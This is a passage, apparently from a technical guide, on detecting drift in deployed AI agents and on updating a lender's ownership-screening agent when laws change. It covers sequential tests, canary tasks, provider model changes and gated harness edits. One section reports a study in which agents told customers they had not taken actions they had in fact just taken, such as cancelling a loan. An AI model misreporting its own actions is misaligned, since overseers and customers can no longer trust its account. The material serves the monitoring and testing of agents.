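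At a 2% error rate, the average step is 0.02 − 0.035 = −0.015, so *S* stays near zero. At 5%, the average step is +0.015, so *S* reaches an alarm level of 3 after about 3/0.015 = 200 checked cases. (The exact average is nearer 150, because the floor at zero limits the effect of good runs, but 200 is a safer figure for planning.)

If the lender audits 5% of its alerts, the auditors need about 13 days, or 4,000 alerts, to check 200 cases. By then the agent has made about 200 errors, and the auditors have seen 10 of them. Auditing 10% would halve the delay.

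A lower alarm level would also shorten the detection time, but it would cause more false alarms. With a level of 3 and a steady 2% error rate, the lender would get about one false alarm every 1,900 checked cases, or every four months. A level of 4 would reduce that to about one a year, but detection would take 18 days instead of 13. The test also helps date the change, since the rise in errors probably began around the last time *S* was zero.

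All of this assumes that labels arrive promptly. In du Pisanie and colleagues' credit model example, a bank that expects 5 of 100 new customers to default within a year has to wait the full year to count the defaults. The lender's audits take less time, but if auditors wait out the 28 days that companies have to report a change of ownership, the 13 days become about 41.

Missing labels are harder to handle than late ones. The lender learns about missed flags only by auditing cleared alerts, and a random audit wastes most of its effort on companies unconnected to the watchlist. Suppose the lender clears 285 alerts a day, 25 of which involve a name resembling one on the list. It could audit 10 of those 25 and 5 of the other 260, and run a separate cumulative sum for each group. To estimate the overall error rate, it would count each error in the first group 2.5 times (25/10) and each error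 in the second 52 times (260/5). The auditors also need their own up-to-date sources, because an auditor using last month's watchlist would miss the same companies as an agent using the same list.

### Adaptive windows and repeated tests

The cumulative sum works best when the operator knows in advance which error rates matter. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) doesn't need this information. It keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part at many different points. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part and reports a change. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a shift.

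In the simplest version, the averages must differ by more than √(ln(4*n*/δ) / 2*m*). Here *n* is the number of results in the window, δ is the accepted chance of a false alarm at each check, and 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁, where *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two parts. Suppose the agent opened scanned documents in 30% of its last 6,000 alerts and now does so in 45%. With δ = 0.01, ADWIN would report the change after about 350 more alerts, or just over a day.

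For a rise in errors from 2% to 5%, the same formula requires more than 8,000 checked cases on each side of the change. A refined version that accounts for the low variance of rare events needs several hundred, still more than the cumulative sum does. ADWIN is therefore better suited to signals the lender can measure on every alert.

Repeating a test also makes false alarms more likely. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, even if nothing changes. Sequential tests avoid this problem, so the operator can check the results as often as it likes. One kind works like a bet that starts with 1 euro. After each checked case, the lender multiplies the stake by the probability of that result at a 5% error rate divided by its probability at a 2% error rate. An error multiplies the stake by 2.5 (0.05/0.02), and a correct answer multiplies it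 by about 0.97 (0.95/0.98).

If the true rate is 2%, the expected value of the stake stays constant, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 euros. If the rate is 5% from the start, the stake reaches 20 euros after about 185 cases.

This test is slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. After 1,000 cases at 2%, the stake would typically be worth a few millionths of a euro, and it would need over 900 cases at 5% to reach 20 euros. The lender could start a new bet every month and raise the target to 240 euros, which keeps the chance of a false alarm within 5% a year. The cumulative sum avoids the problem because it never falls below zero, but its false alarm risk has no such limit, and it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough.

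### Signals in the agent's steps

The harness can log every tool call, so tool-use frequencies, run length and retries take almost no extra work to monitor. A rise in these often means that a tool has changed. For example, GPT-5 kept calling the tools that Li and colleagues had removed from their simulated shop.

A fall in the number of calls can be worse than a rise. After the register's switch to fractions, the screening agent would find no owner with 25 or more, so it might stop searching the watchlist. Its runs would become shorter and cheaper, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. The lender should therefore set alarms for both rises and falls. It should also compare files of the same type, because longer ownership chains need more calls even if the agent works as before.

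Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines 12 signals into an Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30*C* + 0.25*T* + 0.25*I* + 0.20*B*

Each letter stands for the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. *C* covers the consistency of responses, *T* covers the choice, order and settings of tools, and *I* covers the coordination between agents. *B* covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error and how often people have to intervene. The index is calculated over a window of the latest 50 interactions, and an alarm goes off if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

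The paper's figures all come from simulation. In 847 workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath says in the abstract that the analysis is simulation-based, but later writes of "our data" and of observation windows of up to 18 months, which a reader could easily mistake for data from deployed agents. How far a simulated agent drifts depends on the simulation's assumptions, so these numbers are not evidence of how often or how quickly real agents drift.

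The index can also miss a complete change in how an agent uses its tools. If all three tool measures fell from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the alarm level.

The baseline, an agent's first 20 interactions, is also very short. A tool that the agent uses in 5% of cases has a 36% chance of not appearing in it. An agent that kept applying a 25% threshold after the law changed could still score a perfect 1. The 12 measures make a useful checklist, but an operator should probably give each one its own alarm instead of averaging them.

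### Novelty alarms and human judgement

In November 2025, Flehmig and colleagues proposed a monitoring framework with two layers. A detector on each data source looks for inputs unlike those the agent has learned from. When it finds one, a transparency tool shows a human operator how the agent is handling that input, for example through the agent's written reasoning. The operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches it to a more cautious mode.

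The transparency layer shows the operator how the agent has responded to something new, because novelty doesn't necessarily mean failure. In the paper's example, an agent monitors the refuelling of ships with liquid hydrogen, and the detector reports an unfamiliar pressure reading. The operator sees that the agent has recognised a possible sign of a leak and has already acted cautiously, so there is no need to intervene.

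The proposal is conceptual, and Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that it lacks extensive empirical testing. They note that many detectors react more strongly to harmless changes in the inputs than to changes in the correct answers, and that an agent's written reasoning can be plausible but misleading. The framework assumes that the agent's software interfaces work and that other measures stop adversarial inputs, so it would need additions to handle a failed register or a hostile applicant.

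For the lender, the main gap is that many harmful changes produce no unusual input. A file with a 24.9% owner looks ordinary, and so does one whose owner joined the watchlist yesterday. Alerts also take time to review. If the detector flagged 10% of files as novel, somebody would have to read the agent's reasoning on 30 alerts a day. The approach seems most useful when a file really is strange and a person has time to think before the agent acts.

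### Canary tasks

A canary task is a fixed task with a known answer that the operator runs repeatedly to check whether the agent has changed. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents that reruns its full test suite every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, the system treats this as drift, writes a corrected prompt and shows it to the operator for approval.

Reacting to every new failure is risky because agents vary from run to run. If an unchanged agent passes each of 100 daily tests 99% of the time, at least one test will fail on 63% of days, and the system would keep repairing a prompt that isn't broken. Rerunning a failed test five times, and repairing the prompt only if three or more reruns fail, would be safer. If the agent normally passes that test 98% of the time, the chance of three or more failures is below 1 in 10,000. If it now passes only half the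 time, the chance is 50%.

The lender could use 20 invented companies, some with long ownership chains and some with an owner who holds exactly 25%. The test runs must not write to the agent's memory or create real cases. When the law or the watchlist format changes, somebody has to update the expected answers, or the canaries will report the corrected agent as faulty.

It also helps to compare results across versions of the agent. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes:

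*D* = P(*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*))

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*, such as answering it or referring it to a person. If an update changes the outcome for 4 of the lender's 100 test alerts, *D* is 4%. The four changes may all be corrections, but the lender knows which alerts to inspect. *D* misses changes that leave the type of outcome the same, such as when the new version still flags the right company but now names the wrong owner.

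### Changes made by the model's provider

Most operators rent their model from a provider, which can change it without telling them. Many providers offer an alias, which is a general name that always points to a recent version. They also offer pinned versions with fixed identifiers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the alias "deepseek-chat" had pointed to ten documented releases in 19 months. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends always using a pinned version and recording it with every run.

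Pinning a model version doesn't fully solve the problem. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all offered versioned identifiers, but none let outsiders verify that the model they receive is the one tested in the published safety evaluation. Some hosting services also store the model's weights with less numerical precision to save money, and only one of seven disclosed the precision for each model. A provider could also change a safety filter or its hidden instructions without changing the weights.

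*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides some field evidence of how often such changes happen. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for over four months. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the most likely first pieces of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing changes, so the researchers compared each 24 measurements with the next 24 and counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

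They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of these affected models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers replied to questions but declined to give details. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs.

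*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's ordinary replies. The researchers look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. Even a tiny change to the model usually makes it give the same word every time. If an unchanged model chose between the two words at random, it would give the same word three times in a row 25% of the time, but it would do so on all five of the researchers' prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

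Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. This is nearly three times the rate in the earlier work, but the two projects covered different endpoints and used different alarm rules. Only one of the eight changes has been directly confirmed. In its changelog, the provider reports that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

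Neither method shows whether a change matters. A new graphics chip can alter the probabilities without affecting any screening decisions. When a probe like this detects a change, the lender should do an extra run of the canary tasks. It should read its contract first, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that explicitly restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

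Providers can also miss problems in their own systems. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's responses. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Chauvin and colleagues report. If a fault hits 16% of requests at random, a daily canary run that sends one request has an 84% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that 20 such runs all avoid it is 3%. A run that does hit the fault can reveal it only if the fault is serious enough to change the answer.

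In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse because of changes in its harness. According to LeadDev, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March, a bug began discarding the agent's earlier reasoning mid-session on 26 March, and a new instruction on 16 April limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The model's weights had not changed, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, neither Anthropic's internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

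An operator with fewer engineers than Anthropic should therefore not rely on complaints or one overall score. If it has logged the model version, harness version and type of case, it can compare results by each of them. So far, the published evidence covers only model endpoints and a coding tool whose users notice bad results quickly.

### Finding the cause and responding

An alarm can be noise, or it can mean that the environment or the agent has changed. To rule out noise, the operator needs to know how much the signal normally varies. If the lender's agent flags an average of 15 alerts a day, the daily count will usually vary between 8 and 22 by chance alone, so a day with 20 flags is unremarkable. Five such days in a row make 100 flags instead of the expected 75, which is about three standard deviations above average. That is hard to explain by chance unless the alerts are related, for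 example because one law firm submitted a batch of similar companies.

The lender can run its canary tasks in two ways to tell whether the agent or its environment has changed. In one, the harness replays recorded responses from the register and the watchlist, so only the agent can differ. In the other, the agent queries the live systems about a few real companies whose owners the lender has just verified by hand.

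| Canaries with recorded responses | Canaries with live systems | Audited errors | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Any | The agent has changed | Restore the last tested harness or memory, or switch to a tested model |
| Pass | Fail | Any | A tool or data source has changed | Have people handle the affected alerts while an engineer fixes the connection |
| Pass | Pass | Rising | New kinds of file, or new correct answers | Compare error rates by type of file and check for rule changes |
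| Pass | Pass | Steady | Noise or harmless drift | Record the alarm and leave the agent alone |

If the agent has changed, running the recorded canaries with an empty memory shows whether a stored note caused the change. If the canaries still fail and the harness is the same version as last week, the provider has probably changed the model.

If both sets of canaries pass but errors are rising, the lender can look at error rates within each type of file. If those rates are unchanged, say 1% for simple files and 4% for layered ones, but layered files have become more common, the cause is data drift. The lender should then improve how the agent handles layered files or send more of them to people. If errors have risen within every type, the correct answers have probably changed, and the compliance officer should check the law and the watchlist before anyone edits the agent. Adjusting the agent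 only in response to reviewers' complaints would mostly teach it to flag less.

More than one cause can be present, and a few canary tasks won't cover every weakness, so the table is only a starting point for finding the cause. A steady error rate is also weak evidence in the first few days, when the auditors may have checked only 30 or 40 cases. If the cumulative sum triggered the alarm, the lender should keep looking for a cause even if all the canary tasks pass.

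Repairing the agent doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. The lender should estimate when the problem began, add a few days as a margin, and run the repaired agent on every alert that the faulty one cleared in that period. For a 13-day delay, that is about 4,000 alerts, which the agent can process in the background. People then need to review only the cases where the new result differs from the old one, starting with companies that have already received a loan.

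## Updating the agent when the law changes

If the compliance officer finds that a new law has changed the correct answers, the agent has probably been giving wrong ones since the day that law took effect. Governments publish most legal changes in advance, so an operator that follows them can often update its agent before it makes any such errors. The work has eight steps:

1. Notice the change.
2. Establish when it takes effect and which cases it covers.
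3. Have an accountable person write it as a rule that a computer can test.
4. Relabel past cases under the new rule.
5. Find the smallest edit to the agent that produces the new answers.
6. Check for regressions, which are cases that the agent handled correctly before the edit and handles wrongly after it.
7. Switch to the new rule on the right date.
8. Keep the old rule for the cases it still governs.

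Suppose the European Commission sets a 15% ownership threshold for mining companies that applies to loan applications received on or after 1 January 2030. The lender's compliance officer is the accountable person.

### When the effective date moves

Dates in published laws can change. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and phases in its duties over several years. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred them by 16 months because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were late. The EU published the regulation in its Official Journal on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties were due to apply.

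| Duty under the AI Act | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Rules on general-purpose models, and penalties | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
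| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendment to the AI Act delayed one part of the Act and expanded another, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A headline such as "AI Act delayed" would therefore mislead an operator. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) advises organisations to confirm which of their systems the Act covers, which deadlines apply to each and which team is responsible.

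Anyone following the legislation could have expected the deferral. The law firm Cuatrecasas had tracked it on its blog since the European Commission proposed it in November 2025 (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text on 16 June. But the old date remained the law until 27 July. If the Official Journal had published the regulation a week later, the high-risk duties would have begun to apply, at least briefly. A cautious operator would have kept preparing until the amendment was in force.

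The date alone doesn't settle which systems a duty covers. Suppose the lender also uses AI to assess the creditworthiness of sole traders. If that system is already in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. The lender therefore has to record when each system entered service and when its design changed. (Whether a particular update is significant enough is a matter for the approval process.)

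The lender can manage AI Act dates in the same way as the date an ownership threshold changes, even though the Act regulates the system itself and the threshold determines which answers the system should give. The change calendar should record the official text behind each date and the day somebody last checked it. The compliance officer should check again a few days before the switch. Law firms' summaries are a good way to hear of a change, but the date has to come from the official text.

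### Models that apply superseded law

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested whether recent models already know the law, using 312 questions about German statutes whose answers differ between an older and a newer version of the law. An AI model wrote the original 697 questions, and legal experts checked them and rejected more than half.

In one question, a tenant emails her landlord in February 2025 to object to the termination of her lease. The objection is valid because the law has accepted any readable text since 1 January 2025, when it stopped requiring a signed letter. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the law did not allow this until August 2017.

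The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for applying the right version of the law. The first two rows cover changes made after the model's training data ended, and the other three cover older events that an earlier version of the law still governs. With dated retrieval, the system works out the relevant date from the question and gives the model only provisions that were in force on that date. The ranges cover two ways of searching those provisions.

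| Model and type of question | Unaided | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, new law | 14% | 17% | 73–75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, new law | 5% | 56% | 70–71% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, old law | 35% | 45% | 48–56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old law | 15% | 63% | 68–73% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, old law | 12% | 15% | 47–48% |

The models rarely warned that they might be out of date. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined to answer 22 of the 115 questions about new law, and ChatGPT-5.1 declined none. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of these questions, but many of them have a yes-or-no answer, and its legal reasoning never got full marks. Web search helped some models a lot, but worked better for recent events than for older ones, probably because search engines favour current versions of a law.

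All five models have since been replaced. Newer models will know about later amendments, but not those made after their training, and knowing more recent law may not help with cases that older law still governs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, gave nine models the facts of real Chinese civil cases decided after the country's new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Some of the cases concerned earlier events, so the old statutes still governed them. Every model scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the old law did. Most errors came from citing the new code in cases governed by the old law.

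The models mostly had the knowledge they needed. When Huang and colleagues showed them a provision and asked which law it came from, they were right at least 88% of the time. They also scored above 80% on the rules for choosing between old and new law, but they didn't apply those rules to the cases. A short reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%.

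In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to recite Chinese statutes as amended in different years. Every model did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, close to the end of its training data. This may explain both kinds of error, because a model may default to the version it recalls best. The study also found that agents with a search tool rarely included a date in their queries.

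Their remedy is to store every version of each article with the dates it was in force, and to exclude any version that doesn't fit the date of the case before the search. An operator can test its own setup with the kinds of question used in *LexKairos* (2026), a benchmark of legal knowledge over time, such as when a given version of a law took effect or which version was in force on a given day.

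A date filter works only if the record of amendments is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four models to check whether answers cited an outdated document. They used internet technical standards, which replace one another much as laws do. In 24 cases, they deleted the replacement from the record, so it listed the old document as still in force. The models also saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations when it had no record, but only 9 when it had the faulty one. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 with no record and 1 with the faulty one.

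Warning the models that the record might be incomplete helped three of the four recover most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms also rose. A second model is therefore a weak safeguard against a gap in the lender's own records, so somebody should regularly compare those records with the official texts. The lender shouldn't need the model to look up a rule as simple as an ownership threshold, because ordinary code can apply the right number.

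### Writing a testable rule

The compliance officer might write the new rule this way: "For applications received on or after 1 January 2030, if the borrower's main business is mining, flag every owner who matches the watchlist and holds at least 15%. Otherwise, the threshold is 25%. Multiply holdings along the ownership chain." An engineer can turn this into a few lines of code that return "flag" or "clear" for any set of facts.

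To write the rule this precisely, the compliance officer must settle questions that a summary would leave open, such as whether a construction group that earns 30% of its income from quarries is a mining company, or whether a holding of exactly 15% counts. The officer should record each answer beside the rule, cite the article of the law that supports it, and mark any answer that is only an interpretation.

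Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, use a similar approach to build tests of whether agents follow rules. They have an AI agent split laws and company policies into small rules that a computer can check, each linked to its source. They argue that these tests are easier to update when regulations change than test scenarios written in ordinary prose, where the rules are only implied.

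A language model can produce a first draft of a rule, but a person should compare it with the law word for word. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models rewrote statutes according to the instructions in an amending act. The result matched the official text exactly in 50% of cases with a single amendment and 21% of cases with a chain of amendments. Some of the mismatches may have been harmless, but replacing "more than" with "at least" would change the meaning of the rule.

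### Relabelling past cases

The labels on the lender's past alerts were correct under the old rule, so an edit that makes the agent follow the new rule will appear to cause errors when tested against them. The lender should keep these labels and use a script to produce a second set by applying the new rule to the stored facts of each case, so nobody has to review the cases by hand. The script should treat every application as if it had arrived after 1 January 2030, since otherwise no label would change.

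The lender can relabel past cases only if it stored the facts behind them. If a record contains only "cleared, no owner at or above 25%", it can't be relabelled when the threshold falls to 15%. The lender needs each owner's exact holding, the company's sector and the dates, including for companies it cleared.

Even a long history may contain few cases that the new law affects. The lender handles about 75,000 alerts a year. If 2% concern mining companies, and 1% of those companies have a watchlisted owner with a holding between 15% and 25%, only 15 labels will change. The lender should add invented cases on either side of each boundary: holdings of 14.9% and 15%, applications received on 31 December and 1 January, and companies that are only partly in mining.

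### A simulated change of rules

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates a system that searches for such edits automatically. The system can change only the harness, so that every change is a readable difference between two texts, with a recorded cause and a test result. Its task is very similar to the lender's. It processes 23,000 alerts, each about an owner whose name matches one on a list or in a news report. The original rule flags an owner if the match is of a type that counts and the owner holds at least 25% at the first link of the ownership chain.

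After 70% of the alerts, the rule changes in one of three ways, each at three levels of severity:

- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some types of match no longer count. Minor negative news reports go first, then all negative news reports, and then domestic politicians as well.
- The threshold applies to the holding multiplied along the whole chain, and 30%, 50% or 70% of cases have more than one link.

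Under the third change, someone who owns 40% of a holding company that owns half of the borrower has an effective stake of 20%, so the agent should no longer flag that person. All three changes make the old agent flag too many people. Reviewers check every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they see every false positive but few of the cases the agent wrongly cleared.

After every 500 alerts, the system looks at the most common visible errors and tries small edits, such as raising the threshold or ignoring one type of match. If no edit passes the test for three rounds in a row, it tries replacing the whole ownership check with another from a small library.

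Each proposed edit has to pass an admission test, or gate, on half of the older cases, relabelled under the new rule. Suppose the system is trying to reduce false positives. Let *n* be the number of past cases that the new rule clears, *b* the number of those that the edit corrects, and *c* the number that it makes wrong. The improvement is *g* = (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is *s* = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, the same formula as for the adaptation gap. The gate admits the edit only if both of these conditions hold:

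- *g* − 1.96*s* > 0, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.
- Of all the cases that the agent previously got right, whether flagged or cleared, the edit makes at most 0.5% wrong.

One rejected edit shows why the gate needs the second condition. The rule had changed to multiplying holdings along the chain, and the system proposed ignoring formal designations (official listings of a person). The edit corrected 287 false positives and created 4 among 4,561 cases. It easily met the first condition, with *g* = 283/4,561 = 6.2% (95% range 5.5% to 6.9%). But it made 864 of the 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong, and the limit was 33. Most of the 864 errors involved designated owners above the threshold, whom the agent would now have cleared.

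Reviewers who audited 5% of the cleared cases would probably have welcomed this edit, because they would have seen 287 false positives disappear and only about 43 of the 864 new errors. About 1,000 alerts into the search, or just over three days at the lender's volume, the system proposed the right repair, a check that multiplies the holdings. This repair cut false positives by 26.3 percentage points and made 21 correct answers wrong (0.31%), so the gate admitted it.

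### Results with and without the gate

The simulation ran ten times for each change and level of severity, or 90 times in all. The table shows results at medium severity on the last 15% of alerts, which the search did not use. Each cell gives the percentage of false positives, then the percentage of missed flags.

| System | Threshold rises to 40% | Negative news no longer counts | Holdings multiplied |
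|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 28.0 / 1.9 | 36.9 / 1.8 | 27.4 / 1.9 |
| Correct update at once | 1.9 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Gate with new labels | 1.9 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 2.0 / 1.9 |
| Gate with old labels | 28.0 / 1.9 | 36.9 / 1.8 | 27.4 / 1.9 |
| No gate | 1.9 / 1.9 | 2.0 / 79.7 | 2.0 / 32.7 |

Over all 90 runs, the gated system accepted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits. None of the accepted edits increased errors on the half of the older cases that the gate hadn't used. With the old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, 470 of which were exactly the correct repair.

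Without the gate, the system accepted any edit that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 alerts. It accepted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful, and the share of missed flags ended above 10% in 49 of the 90 runs. A manager who looked only at false positives couldn't have told this system from a perfect one. The ungated system did well when the threshold rose, because flagging fewer people was then the right response.

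The type of change also determined how large an edit the system needed. Small edits were enough when the threshold rose or some matches stopped counting. When holdings had to be multiplied along the chain, a version limited to small edits proposed 1,890, and the gate admitted none, because no threshold at the first link gives the same answers as multiplying. For the lender, a lower threshold for mining needs only a new number, but the EU's test of who controls a company through contracts or voting arrangements would need a new component.

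The gate also blocked some correct repairs because of a flaw in how it measures regressions. At the highest severity of the multiplication rule, the system found and kept the right repair in only five of ten runs, and the gate rejected it 24 times. The simulated agent's answer flips at random in 2% of cases, and the same cases flip before and after an edit. Where the old check was wrong, a flip made the answer right by luck, and after the correct repair the same flip makes it wrong. By a rough calculation from the published rates, the old check was wrong in 21% of all cases, so these lucky answers make up 0.42% of all cases. That is about 0.54% of the cases the old agent got right, just over the 0.5% limit.

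Raising the limit to 1% solved the problem in all ten runs without letting through any harmful edits. Akhtyamov suggests basing the limit on the expected amount of random error. The lender could estimate this by running the unchanged agent twice on the same cases and counting how many correct answers turn wrong. It should also have someone read the apparent regressions before rejecting a promising edit, since reading 40 cases takes an afternoon at most.

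A good edit can also fail the first condition when the rule affects few cases. An edit that breaks nothing has to correct at least four cases in a large set to pass, because 4 − 1.96√4 is just above zero and 3 − 1.96√3 is below it. The lender's 15 mining cases would be enough, but two or three would not.

### How far the simulation applies

The data are synthetic. The agent is a fixed rule with random errors, and the program that proposes edits draws them from a short list that always includes the right repair. Neither is a language model. The experiment therefore tests whether the gate can tell good edits from bad ones, but not whether an AI system could come up with the good ones. A language model writing new instructions in free text could also cause regressions that no edit on the list would.

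The finding of no harmful edits is weaker than it sounds. The gate used one half of the history and the check for harm used the other, but both halves came from the same period and were labelled by the same rule, so an edit that passed on one would almost always pass on the other, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The comparison with the ungated system is more informative, although it assumes that reviewers see 5% of cleared cases. Both results also assume that the person who wrote the new rule got it right.

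All three simulated changes relaxed the rule, but the mining threshold would tighten it. An agent that kept using 25% would miss cases it should flag, and reviewers would see few of those errors. A system that waits for visible errors before proposing a change might take months to react. The lender should therefore start the update from its change calendar.

Starting early also removes most of the need for an automatic search. In the simulation, the gated system made fewer errors during the changeover than an engineer who installed the correct update after 2,000 alerts, or about a week at the lender's volume, except under the most severe multiplication rule. But the simulation assumed that delay, and a lender with the update ready on the effective date would have none. An automatic search seems most useful for changes that arrive without notice. The gate is useful in either case, because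 engineers also make harmful edits.

### Testing the whole agent after an edit

A small edit to the harness can affect rules that nobody meant to change. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) measured how much the harness matters in a simulated retail bank. Four models each handled 156 customer cases with five different harnesses, for 3,120 runs in total. The bank's manual had 11 groups of rules, most based on EU law, such as a customer's right to withdraw from a loan within 14 days.

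Qwen3.8-flash-next handled between 82.1% and 93.6% of cases correctly, depending on the harness. It was the best of the four models with one harness and the worst with another. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. Across the four models, the evidence that the harness affects some more than others fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). All four were mid-sized models with reasoning switched off, so stronger models may behave differently.

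The harness that did worst for Qwen removed the manual from the instructions and gave the model a search tool instead. An operator might make the same change when new laws have made its manual too long. Across all four models, the agent broke a rule in 17.1% of runs where its searches found no relevant section, compared with 10.3% where they found one. Some of these failures involved rules that the agents had always followed when the whole manual was in their instructions. After any change to how the agent receives its rules, the lender should therefore test every rule, including those that haven't changed.

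In another harness, a second copy of the same model reviewed each action before it took effect. This cut the share of runs with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without making the agent refuse more legitimate requests. It also needed about 1.8 times as much input text. The reviewer didn't help with the 14-day limit, probably because it miscounted the days as the agent did. With every harness, agents got about 30% of these withdrawal cases wrong. Huyut recommends ordinary code for rules that depend on dates or running totals.

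The test must also check what the agent did, not only what it wrote. In 26% of the runs with a violation, the agent told the customer that it had not taken an action it had just taken. Two AI models identified these cases, and a human check of a sample mostly agreed. In one case, the agent cancelled a loan after the deadline, then said it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed. Anyone who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. The lender's regression test should likewise compare the new labels with the flags the agent entered in the system, not with its written summaries.

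### Switching on the right date and keeping the old rule

The lender can install the new rule weeks before it applies, as long as the code applies it only to the right cases, which it can do with a table of dates.

| Sector | Threshold | Applications received from | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 25% | Start of records | 31 December 2029 |
| Mining | 15% | 1 January 2030 | No end date |
| All others | 25% | Start of records | No end date |

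The code looks up the row that fits the case and gives the agent a single number, so the model never compares dates or chooses between two versions of the law. If the EU postpones the change a week before it applies, as it did with the AI Act, the compliance officer changes two dates in the table and nobody has to edit the code. A second person should check any change to the dates, because a mistyped year would switch off the new rule without an error message.

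Laws differ in which event determines the version that applies to a case. Suppose a mining company applies for a loan on 20 December 2029, and the agent processes the application on 10 January 2030. Under the rule in this example, the threshold is 25%, because the application arrived before the change. If the law had referred to the date of the lender's decision, the threshold would be 15%. A law might also require the lender to recheck its existing customers by a deadline, which would produce a burst of extra alerts. The compliance officer has to find these rules in the law's transitional provisions, and the lender has to store whichever date matters.

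Before the switch, the lender should run the agent with its clock set to the day before the change, the day itself and the day after. The expected answers for the canary tasks should change on the same day as the rule. The lender should also have people check the first few days of mining alerts, whether flagged or cleared, because real cases may differ from the simulated ones.

When a rule takes effect the day it is announced, the lender can't finish all eight steps in time. While it works through them, it can have the agent send every case the rule might affect to a person. If the new rule is stricter, that should include cleared cases as well as flagged ones.

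The lender will still need the old threshold long after the last application from 2029. An inspector may ask in 2032 why the agent cleared a mining company with a watchlisted 18% owner in November 2029, and that decision was correct only under the old rule. The lender should store the version of the rule with every decision. When it reruns past alerts after a fault, it should apply the rule that governed each case at the time. Otherwise, the rerun would flag companies the agent was right to clear.

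## Which updates need new regulatory approval

An edit that passes the operator's own tests may still need outside approval. If the law required an assessment before the agent's first use, that assessment covered one version, with a particular model, harness and set of rules. An agent that is never edited will eventually apply an outdated rule. But if every edit needs a new assessment, the agent must either stop work or keep applying the outdated rule until the assessment is finished.

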